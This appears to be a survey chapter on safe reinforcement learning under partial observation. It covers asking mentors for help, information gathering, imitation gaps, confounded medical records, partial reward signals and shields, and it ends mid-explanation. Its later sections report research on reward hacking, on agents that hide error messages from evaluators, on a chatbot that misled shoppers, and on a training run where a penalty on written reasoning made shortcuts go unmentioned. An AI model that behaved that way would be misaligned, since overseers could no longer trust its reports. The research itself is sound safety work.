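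### Asking for help

A mentor can tell the agent which door is safe before it tries either, but it is hard for the agent to know when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one.

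They also give conditions under which the agent can ask less and less often, and its total risk approaches the mentor's. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Another is that advice carries over between similar situations:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action in that situation. If L = 0.1, reusing the mentor's action from a situation 0.01 away raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.001.

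Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to reward in the 2025 work. Without resets, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. Progress may be very slow, because their bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps for n = 1 and about 4 million times as many for n = 10.

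Similarity is useful only if the agent measures it by features that matter. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied the Procgen game CoinRun. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test. The agent had learned to run right, and it ignored coins along the way. When it asked for help, a second agent trained under the test conditions chose its next action. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

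With five of the methods, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities were unusually uncertain compared with training. All five improved the score, but the agent mostly asked after it had missed the coin and reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Two other methods were based on detecting anomalies, either in the image or in the agent's internal representation of it. These did better than the first five, but asking at random did about as well as they did, and also clearly beat the uncertainty-based methods.

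Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The controller that received the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The agent had apparently learned no representation of the coin. Training more copies of the agent on the same levels would probably not have exposed this gap, because they would all have run right.

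Asking for help at random is a poor defence against a single lethal decision. An agent that asks on a random 20% of steps would face the two doors alone in 80% of cases, so its risk of death would fall only from 30% to 24%.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving agent that asks for expert advice when either its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty is high compared with recorded values. Fixed thresholds work badly because typical uncertainty changes as the agent learns. However, a relative threshold may miss an unfamiliar situation if most of the recorded ones were also unfamiliar.

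*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the CoinRun work to 19 environments, 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to hand over control to an expert. The agents had no access to the expert during training, and using its help lowered their score. No method came first in more than three environments, and in several, asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods. The experts were simulated and every request carried the same penalty, so the results may not carry over to human supervisors.

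Controllers trained under the test conditions did much better, so better timing was possible. In 15 of the 19 environments, they benefited from seeing the raw observations as well as the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to work alone does not seem to acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

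## Policies that act without gathering information

An agent that lacks a fact can sometimes find it out by taking another sensor reading, running a test or slowing down before a blind corner. Many trained agents don't do this, even when it takes little time or effort. Some never discover during training that gathering information increases their reward, and others learn from teachers that didn't need to gather it.

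### What a second look is worth

The rover gets a reward of 1 for crossing the frozen lake if the ice is sound and −20 if it is weak. Even after one reading indicates that the ice is sound, crossing is too risky, so the rover should go around the lake for a reward of 0.

The value of information is what an agent gains on average by choosing after an observation instead of before it:

Σₒ P(o) V(bₒ) − V(b)

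Here b is the present belief, bₒ is the belief after observation o, and V is the expected reward of the best choice under a belief. Leaving aside any penalty for observing, the value of an observation is never negative, because an agent can ignore what it observes. A single reading of the ice has zero value, because the rover goes around the ice no matter what the sensor shows.

A second reading can change the decision. Two independent readings are both "sound" on 66.6% of lakes: 64.8% where the ice is sound and 1.8% where it is weak. The probability of weak ice after two such readings is therefore 0.027. A rover that crosses only in this case gets an average reward of 0.648 − 20 × 0.018 = 0.288 per lake, before any penalty for taking readings. It can stop if the first reading is "weak", so it takes 1.78 readings per lake on average, and taking them is worthwhile if the penalty for each is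 less than about 0.16.

The table extends the rule to more readings. The rover crosses only if all of them are "sound". The table is for readings with independent errors, which real sensors do not guarantee.

| Readings | Reward per lake | Lakes with a fall | Chance of a fall in 100 lakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 1.8% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.54% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.492 | 0.16% | 15% |

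The rover that takes two readings falls in more often than the rover that takes none, because the readings can lead it to cross. An agent that maximizes reward will use information to take risks that raise its expected reward, so better information alone does not make it safer. Reward is also a poor measure of how much a reading improves safety. Under this rule, the fourth reading adds only 0.017 to the reward per lake but prevents 70% of the remaining falls.

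Gathering information usually has drawbacks. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives the example of inspecting a bridge, which requires closing it to traffic and may still miss a flaw. An agent that plans with a POMDP can weigh such drawbacks against the benefits because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, the framework doesn't separate actions that change the world from actions that gain information, and any action may do both. In their example, a robot drives forward, crashes, and learns from the crash that it was in a dead end.

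### Why learning misses the look

A planner with a correct model can calculate the value of two readings, but a learning agent has to discover it by trial. Looking brings no immediate reward, and it leads to reward later only if the rover looks again, crosses when both readings are "sound" and otherwise stays off the ice. Until the rover has learned this whole sequence, each look only uses up time or energy, so training pushes it to look less.

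Suppose the rover starts by choosing at random between looking, crossing and walking round. On about one lake in 40, it happens to look exactly twice, read "sound" both times and then cross. Most of these crossings earn 1 but a few earn −20, so the rover needs about 250 of them before it can be reasonably confident that their average reward is positive. Collecting that many takes about 10,000 lakes, and the rover falls in on about 1,000 of them.

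Some planning methods rule out deliberate looking altogether. QMDP, which comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, first calculates the value Q(s, a) of each action as if the agent could always see the state. It then picks the action with the highest average under the current belief:

Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

Sutton and Barto explain in the course slides *Partial Observability* that this method in effect assumes all uncertainty will disappear after one step. It therefore can't produce policies that act to gain information.

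Suppose the rover can also wait, with a reward of 0, while looking has a reward of −0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99. QMDP assumes that the rover will see the ice at the next step whatever it does now. It gives waiting a value of 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79 and looking a value of 0.74, so the rover waits. The rover learns nothing by waiting, so the calculation gives the same result at every step and it waits forever. Sutton and Barto add that QMDP can work surprisingly well. It should work best when the agent's ordinary actions also provide information, as when a robot sees more of a corridor by driving along it.

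### Teachers that never need to look

Because trial and error is slow, designers often train an agent, called the student, to copy a teacher. In a simulator, the teacher can have privileged information, such as the position of every pedestrian, so it learns the task quickly. The student then learns to predict the teacher's actions from its own, more limited observations. But the teacher never needs to gather information, so the student has no examples of that behavior to copy.

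*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows what the student learns instead, using a task called Poisoned Doors. An agent faces N doors. One has a combination lock whose code never changes, and opening it earns a reward of 1. The others are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, earns 2, and the rest earn −2.

An agent that can't tell the unlocked doors apart should learn the code by trial and error and earn 1 every time. The teacher knows which door is worth 2 and opens it immediately. A student that copies the teacher sees the teacher open each unlocked door equally often, so it picks one at random and earns an average of −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), where N is the number of doors. The average is −0.67 with four doors and −1.56 with ten.

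Weihs and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If imitation succeeds perfectly, the student's policy for an observation o is the average of the teacher's policy over all the states that produce o:

π_student(a | o) = E[ π_teacher(a | s) | o ]

They call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a line and the agent starts in the middle. The teacher walks straight to the goal. A student that imitates the teacher but can see only one square ahead goes left half the time and right half the time, so it wanders. If each end is 20 squares away, the student needs 381 steps on average. An agent that picked a direction, walked until it could see the end and turned back if necessary would need 39 on average.

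Reinforcement learning after imitation may not correct the bad policy the student learned by imitating. In Poisoned Doors, the student would have to unlearn its habit of opening unlocked doors and then find the code by chance. The table gives the average reward for the best of ten random settings of each method.

| Training | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0 |
| Imitation alone | −0.59 |
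| Imitation and reinforcement learning | −0.17 |
| ADVISOR | 1 |

ADVISOR, the remedy of Weihs and colleagues, trains an extra copy of the student by imitation alone. The real student imitates the teacher when this copy can predict the teacher's action. When it can't, the teacher is probably using information the student lacks, so the student learns mainly from reward. The method also helped in more realistic tasks, though not in all of them. In a simulated home, it raised the share of successful trips to a given position from 79% to 88%, but in a search for objects, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better (32% against 30%).

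The imitation gap can lead a student into danger when only the teacher knows where the hazard is. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020) tested this in two small grid worlds in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*. Each move gives a reward of −2, reaching the goal gives 20 and hitting the hazard gives −100. In Frozen Lake, the hazard is a patch of weak ice that only the teacher can see, so the student should walk round the lake. In Tiger Door, the student can press a button that reveals which of two places is the goal and which is the hazard.

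| Task | Best policy that sees the state | Best policy for the student | Student that copied the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | 4 | −26.6 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | 2 | −54 |

The Tiger Door figures are consistent with a random guess. Seven moves give a reward of −14, and an even chance of +20 or −100 averages −40, for a total of −54. The detour to the button takes only two extra moves, but the teacher never makes it.

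The same thing happened in a driving simulator, where a child ran out from behind a parked truck in half of the runs. The teacher's input included whether the child was there, and the teacher slowed down only when the child was. The student's camera images looked the same in both cases until the child appeared, so the student approached at speed and often braked too late. Slowing down at the truck would have given the student time to detect the child and react.

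Warrington and colleagues' remedy, A2D, repeatedly lets the student act, adjusts the teacher so that copying it earns the student more reward, and then has the student copy the adjusted teacher. On Frozen Lake, the student drowns if it copies a teacher that crosses the ice, so the teacher learns to walk round. A2D found the best student policy in both grid worlds and avoided collisions with the child. It requires a simulator that reveals the full state and a teacher that can be retrained. ADVISOR can work with a fixed teacher, but the student must be able to practise and earn rewards.

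### Detecting what the teacher knew

If the designer has only demonstrations, the student can at least learn which of them depended on hidden information. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict two expert demonstrations from the same situation, and let it see one while predicting the other. If seeing one improves the prediction, the expert must have known something that the model did not.

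Suppose experts cross a lake on the left 45% of the time and on the right 45% of the time, depending on where the ice is weak, and walk round 10% of the time regardless. A model that can't see the weak patch gives the left path a probability of 0.45. Once it has seen another expert take the left path on the same lake, the probability rises to 0.9. The model's confidence in a path y is the ratio of the two:

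C = P(y) / P(y, given that another expert chose y)

For the left path this is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. For the way round it is 0.1/0.1 = 1, because seeing another expert walk round doesn't change the probability the model gives that path. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the chance that it picks a path no expert would have taken on that lake is at most 1 − C on average.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake with a model that could see the weak patch in half the episodes. They accepted only paths whose confidence was within 0.05 of 1. When the patch was visible, the model crossed the lake as the experts did. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected the crossings and kept the paths around the lake.

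They present this as a proof of concept. The method needs two independent demonstrations of each situation, and it works only if the experts sometimes take a path that is safe in every case. If the experts always crossed, it would have nothing to accept. It also can't teach the student to press the button in Tiger Door, because no expert ever presses it. The probabilities may be inaccurate too. In a separate language test, the confidence sometimes came out above 1, which is impossible for a well-calibrated model.

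### Records that leave out the reason

Hospital records have a similar gap, except that the teacher is a doctor and nobody wrote down what the doctor saw. A hidden confounder is a fact that affects both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the data.

Suppose a group of patients have identical records, but doctors can see at the bedside that half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. A drug raises the survival rate of severe cases from 40% to 60% and lowers that of mild cases from 95% to 90%. Doctors give it to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Because most treated patients are severely ill, the drug appears to lower survival.

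| Policy | Survival estimated from the records | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Always treat | 63% | 75% |
| Doctors' own decisions | 76.25% | 76.25% |

An agent that learned from these records would withhold the drug from everyone. It would do much worse than the doctors while expecting to do much better, and more records of the same kind would not correct it. The records could also make gathering information seem harmful. If doctors order an extra test mainly for patients who look very ill, tested patients will die more often than untested ones, and the agent may learn to avoid the test.

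The best-known attempt to learn treatment from such data concerns sepsis, an extreme response to infection. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that used reinforcement learning on intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

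According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), a 2019 critique suggested that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. The usual treatments have consistently low rewards for these patients because many of them die. Rarer treatments have few records, so overestimation bias can make some of them look better than they are, even if the records are complete.

Hidden confounders make the error harder to notice. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) recounts an experiment by Oberst and Sontag, who learned a treatment policy from simulated sepsis records and estimated its value with several standard methods. The estimates were too high, and the policy did poorly when they ran it in the simulator, a check that nobody can safely make with real patients.

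Comparisons with doctors have a further flaw. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that the usual method models doctors as choosing treatments at random, with the frequencies in the records. In the invented example, doctors treat half of the patients. Treating a random half would give 71.25% survival, five percentage points less than the doctors achieve by choosing whom to treat. A doctor who knows more than the system may therefore get better results than the system despite a lower estimated value.

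*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) tries to measure how far such estimates can be trusted by calculating how strongly an unrecorded fact would have to influence treatment to cast doubt on which policy is best. In the invented example, severity changes the odds of treatment from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Doctors would have to judge whether an influence that strong is plausible on their ward.

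*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) accounts for possible gaps in the recorded information during learning. It applies this method to intensive-care records covering the 72 hours after the onset of sepsis, and states that doctors probably used information missing from the database. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* instead examines whether models can predict the course of the disease from the treatments patients received. These checks can expose an overconfident policy, but they can't recover the missing information.

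### Using hidden facts in training without copying a teacher

When the hidden fact is available during training, the agent can benefit from it without imitating anyone. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. The agent needs only the actor after training, so the critic can use the hidden fact. This is called an asymmetric actor-critic method.

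The critic needs the rover's history as well as the state. Looking doesn't change the ice, so a critic given only the state of the ice assigns the same value before and after a look and can't credit the rover for looking. On sound ice, a rover that follows the two-reading rule has a value of 0.81 before any reading, because it has an 81% chance of reading "sound" twice and crossing. After two such readings the value is 1. On weak ice, the value is −1.8 before any reading and −20 after two "sound" readings. Averaged over the rover's belief at each point, the value rises from 0.288 to 0.43.

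Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that the history can be combined with any privileged signal about the state without biasing the direction in which training moves the policy:

E[ Q(h, i, a) | h ] = Q(h, a)

Here h is the history and i is the signal. The signal might be one extra sensor or the action of a teacher that sees the full state. Using the teacher's action lets a designer draw on the teacher's knowledge without making the student copy the teacher. In the experiments, well-chosen signals worked as well as or better than the full state.

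A better critic can evaluate an information-gathering action only after the actor has tried it. In Warrington and colleagues' grid worlds, reinforcement learning with a privileged critic still failed to find a good policy within the training budget. In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a version that weights the critic's estimates by the agent's belief. They prove that the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that observations are informative enough to distinguish different beliefs.

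Copying a teacher remains faster when the student can nearly always infer the state. Cai and colleagues prove that copying is efficient if an agent that knew the previous state could always deduce the current one from its latest action and observation. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) relax this condition, requiring only that the student be almost certain of the state. They measure the student's doubt at each step as 1 minus the probability of the most likely state. If total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the student computes its belief correctly, copying loses at most twice the sum of these doubts. Over 100 steps, an average doubt of 0.1% limits the loss to 0.2, but an average doubt of 1% gives a bound of 2, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

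Song and colleagues compared copying with reinforcement learning on simulated walking and running robots. Copying became less competitive as they added random noise to the motors, since noise makes the state harder to infer. However, training the teacher with motor noise could improve the student. A teacher trained this way tends to act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses them. On the frozen lake, such a teacher would leave a wider margin around the weak patch. This helps a student that is slightly unsure of its position, but not one that has no idea where the patch is, and neither student learns to gather information.

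Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, did train robots to look. In one task, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist has to search a cluttered shelf for an object. During training, the critic also receives outputs such as the object's position in the image, so it can tell when a camera movement is making progress. The policy learns by imitating recorded actions, each weighted by

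exp( A / β )

where A is how much better the action was than the policy's average, according to the critic, and β sets how selective the imitation is. With β = 1, an action that was better by 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one.

The recordings begin with a small number of imperfect demonstrations, 100 in one of the simulated tasks, and the robot then adds its own attempts. The demonstrations partly avoid the exploration problem, because the robot doesn't have to learn to search from scratch. Across eight tasks, some of them simulated, on three kinds of robot, the method beat both plain imitation and the same algorithm without the privileged critic. Once the search policy had found the object, a general-purpose robot policy that was poor at searching could take over and grasp it.

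Hu and colleagues reward the robot for completing the task rather than for reducing uncertainty in general, because a robot rewarded only for reducing uncertainty may search the empty back of a shelf as readily as the place where a toy is likely to be. Their robots could also look in the wrong place without much harm, whereas a car that edges past a parked truck to see around it takes a risk by looking.

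All of these methods need the missing fact to be available at some point in training. A simulator can supply the position of the weak ice, and a laboratory can fit extra cameras. If a doctor's impression of a patient was never recorded, no critic can learn from it, and the hospital would have to start recording such impressions.

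## Rewards and safety signals that see only part of the outcome

Even an agent that sees the whole state can learn unsafe behaviour if the sensor, program or person that scores it sees only part of the result. Training favours whatever earns a high score, so it will also favour harm that the scorer misses.

### Collisions that the sensor misses

Suppose a warehouse robot has a contact sensor that detects 60% of its collisions. The designer trains the robot under a constraint that it average at most 0.05 recorded collisions per episode. The robot can meet this limit while averaging 0.05 / 0.6, or about 0.083, actual collisions per episode. That is one collision every 12 episodes, when the designer meant to allow one every 20.

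A designer who knows the detection rate can lower the limit to 0.03. This works only if the rate stays at 60% whatever the robot does. Suppose the sensor covers just the front bumper, and 60% of collisions were frontal when the designer measured the rate. Cutting corners between the shelves saves time but often scrapes the robot's side, which the sensor doesn't cover.

| Policy | Frontal collisions per episode (recorded) | Side collisions per episode (unrecorded) | Total |
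|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Careful driving | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Cutting corners | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Careful driving and cutting corners both meet the limit of 0.03. Cutting corners earns more reward, so training favors it, and the detection rate falls to about 4%. This can happen even if the robot has no information about its sensor, because side scrapes are not penalized during training. More data would not help, since every scrape is recorded as a step without a collision.

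The problem is easier if the agent can tell when a score is missing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies tasks in which a monitor sometimes hides the reward, for example when a human supervisor leaves the room. In one example, going up leads to gold, while going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, and the agent can never observe which. After enough exploration, the agent assumes the worst about any outcome it still doesn't know, so it takes the gold. The warehouse robot can't be cautious in this way because its sensor returns zero both when it misses a collision and when there is none.

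### When the reward itself is wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave an early general account of this problem. They add a corruption function C to an MDP, so that the agent in state s observes

R_observed(s) = C( s, R_true(s) )

In one hypothetical example, a household robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because its reward sensor short-circuits there. In a real case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. Unlike random noise, these reward errors don't average out over time, because they depend on the state and the agent chooses which states to visit.

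Without some assumption about the corruption, no algorithm can solve the problem. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every environment then has a counterpart in which each state's true reward is 1 minus the original, but a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. An agent can't distinguish the two, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 per step, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

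Favourable conditions help surprisingly little. Even when an agent can reach any state and stay there, most states have a fairly high true reward, and only two of the 100 states that could be corrupt actually are, an ordinary agent can lose 0.99 reward per step out of a possible 1. So can an agent that knows about the corruption and treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. Both agents learn a state's reward only by being in that state, so no other observation contradicts a corrupt state's high reward.

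Their remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from elsewhere. If at most q states give corrupt readings, the agent can learn a state's true reward when it can observe that reward from one state known to be reliable or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at least three of them must agree on the correct reward. For the warehouse robot, a person could inspect the bodywork after a random sample of episodes. In 100 episodes of cutting corners, the inspector would find about 52 collisions, while the sensor would have recorded 2.

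A majority vote fails if the viewpoints share a blind spot, as when several cameras are mounted on the same side of an aisle. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover irreversible accidents that happen while the agent is still learning the true rewards.

### Evaluators who see part of what happened

The best-known early case with a human evaluator comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project with DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. An algorithm then found a reward function that explained their choices and trained the agent on it, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this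 by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of such cases. In this theory, the agent sees the full state, while the evaluator sees only observations. The evaluator uses them to form a belief about what happened and prefers the run with the higher expected return (total reward) under that belief. If a given run always produces the same observations, RLHF trains the agent to maximize this estimated return, G_obs, instead of the true return, G.

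The difference between the two splits into an overestimation error E⁺, which is how far the estimate exceeds the true return, and an underestimation error E⁻, which is how far it falls short. Only one of them can be above zero in any single run. Averaged over all the runs of a policy, this gives

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where J is the policy's true average return and J_obs is its average return in the evaluator's estimate. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

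- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher. The agent looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻ is lower and J is lower. The agent gives up real value to prevent the evaluator from underestimating it.

At least one of these must occur whenever the policy that maximizes J_obs does not maximize J and the policy that maximizes J does not maximize J_obs. RLHF's policy then has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

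Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it while suppressing error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt succeeds half the time and returns 10 when it does. A visible failure returns −4, a hidden failure −5, and skipping 0. If the log shows nothing, the evaluator thinks a hidden failure and a skipped installation are equally likely, so it estimates the return at −2.5.

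| Agent's choice | True average return | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | −2.5 |
| Install and show errors | 3 | 3 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.5 | 3.75 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide errors. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 80% whenever the log showed no errors, because they would then rate showing errors above hiding them.

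Suspicion causes trouble in their other example, where a successful installation is silent by default. The agent can add a flag that prints a long log, which the evaluator dislikes. Suppose a silent success is worth 10, a success with a long log 8, a visible failure −4 and skipping 0, and that attempts again succeed half the time. Installing with default logging is then the best choice, with an average value of 3.

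An evaluator who thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning success estimates its value at 1. The long log then looks best, with an average of 2, so the agent overjustifies. An evaluator who puts the chance at 90% estimates the value of every silent log at 9, so the agent does best by skipping the installation. With these numbers, default logging never looks best, however much the evaluator trusts a silent log, because skipping the installation also produces a silent log and carries no risk of an error message.

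### Modelling what the evaluator could see

If the designer knows what the evaluator believed after each observation, the learning algorithm can account for those beliefs. Suppose the evaluator thinks a silent log means success with 10% probability and skipping with 90%, and values the log at 1. If other feedback shows that skipping is worth 0, a silent success must be worth 10.

This calculation isn't always possible. In the first example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command that suppresses errors. The feedback therefore reveals only the average of the two returns, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each case is. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely and the average is 10, the returns could be 10 and 10, or 0 and 20. An algorithm that inferred a return of 20 for a success with suppressed errors could still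 train the agent to hide them.

A change to the returns doesn't affect the feedback if it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible sequence of observations. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of such changes that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. If the set contains only zero, the feedback determines the returns up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. That condition holds in the example with silent successes but not in the one with hidden errors.

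Lang and colleagues tested four settings of these two examples with simulated evaluators. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that used the evaluator's exact beliefs found it in three settings, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns. But beliefs differ from person to person, and in a complex environment people don't form beliefs about the whole state.

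### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks (solutions that earn reward without doing the task as intended), accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

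Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought it had improved greatly, even though the solutions got worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones fallen from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, the 61% fall greatly exaggerates the decline in open discussion, perhaps because the model still mentioned many shortcuts but in fewer or different words.

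In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, which might have appeared anyway as the model got better at earning reward. The figures also don't show that the model was deliberately hiding anything, since training can remove a habit of mentioning shortcuts without the model planning to conceal them. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so its percentages may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon.

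Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning out of training keeps it more useful for monitoring, but the record was incomplete even at the start of the run, when the model took about one shortcut in nine without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### More sensors and later checks

Robots still exploit what a camera misses. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *SOLE-R1* that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 score a robot's progress from video, the robot quickly learns behaviour that looks successful but isn't. They trained a specialized model to estimate progress by comparing recent frames with the start of the task. Its training videos included failures, made by inserting random actions into successful demonstrations or playing parts of them backwards, so the model learned to lower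 its estimate when a robot moved further from completing the task.

Robots learned 24 of 40 new tasks from scratch with this model as their only source of reward, compared with fewer than 10 when the reward came from the strong general-purpose models tested. Interpreting the video better therefore prevented many failures, but it can't recover what the camera didn't record.

Touch can supply some of that information. *TaRL* (2026) compares a reward learned from video with one learned from tactile sensors as a robot assembles gears. The visual reward rises quickly but stops rising when the gripper reaches the gear, before the robot has done the difficult part. The tactile reward keeps rising until the assembly succeeds. Vision is still useful for finding the object, so the two rewards cover different parts of the task.

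An extra sensor helps only if it shows something that affects success. *MVR* (2026) rewards simulated robots using video from several viewpoints. Adding a camera on the robot's wrist gave an average success rate of 0.51 over ten tasks, compared with 0.54 without it, but this difference was well within the variation between results. The wrist camera helped in tasks that depend on close contact, such as unplugging a peg, and slightly hurt in some that need only broad arm movements. In a separate task where objects heavily blocked the view, a humanoid robot trained with multi-view video rewards scored 956, compared with 602 for one trained on the task reward alone. Because the second robot had no video reward, the comparison does not show how much a second viewpoint adds to a first.

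Sometimes nobody can see the harm until later, however many sensors there are. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A shopper who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. Otherwise, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when a suitable product was available for $600 gave 0.75.

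When shoppers rated the chatbot immediately after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but their average utility fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, the chatbot falsely told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the three options had that resolution.

Liang and colleagues then had another language model simulate what happened after the purchase, and collected ratings only after the shopper had seen the result. Utility now rose during training and ended above zero, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions was 8K. They obtained similar improvements with restaurant recommendations and course advice, and human participants in a study also had higher utility and satisfaction.

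Even an inaccurate simulation can help if it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, because the chatbot then can't raise its rating by making the shopper too optimistic. Simulating the outcome also avoids exposing real people to bad advice during training. But the shopper still has to find out about the harm. Someone who learns that a television is 8K but never hears of a cheaper one that would have done as well may rate the advice to buy it highly.

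## Methods that block or discourage risky actions under partial observation

A penalty can teach an agent to avoid harm only if the training signal records that harm, and usually only after the agent has caused some. A shield instead removes any action that could lead to an unsafe transition before the agent can take it. The velocity filter for robots among obstacles did something similar, but it relied on known positions. An agent that can't see its state needs a shield that checks each action against every state it might be in.

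### A shield worked out by hand

Suppose a boat drifts down a foggy river that is three squares wide. The current carries it down one row per step, so it can't stop. At each step the agent steers left, straight or right, and the banks keep the boat on the river.

- **Row A:** The boat starts in the middle. Steering left takes it to the left square of row B, and steering right takes it to the right square. Steering straight takes it through an eddy, which either leaves it in the middle or pushes it to the right.
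- **Row B:** The water is clear, and the boat goes where the agent steers it.
- **Row C:** There are rocks on the left and right, with a gap in the middle. Below this row is a calm pool with no dangers.

All the squares look the same in the fog, so the shield has to track the belief support, the set of squares where the boat might be. After action a and observation o, a support B becomes

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′) > 0 }

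This is the belief update without the probabilities. A state is in the support if the agent could have reached it and received that observation there. Steering left from row A gives the support {left}, while steering straight gives {middle, right}.

The next step is to compute the winning region, the set of all supports from which the agent can keep the safety rule forever. The calculation starts with every support that contains no unsafe state. It then repeatedly deletes any support from which every action might lead to an unsafe state or a deleted support, until no more can be deleted.

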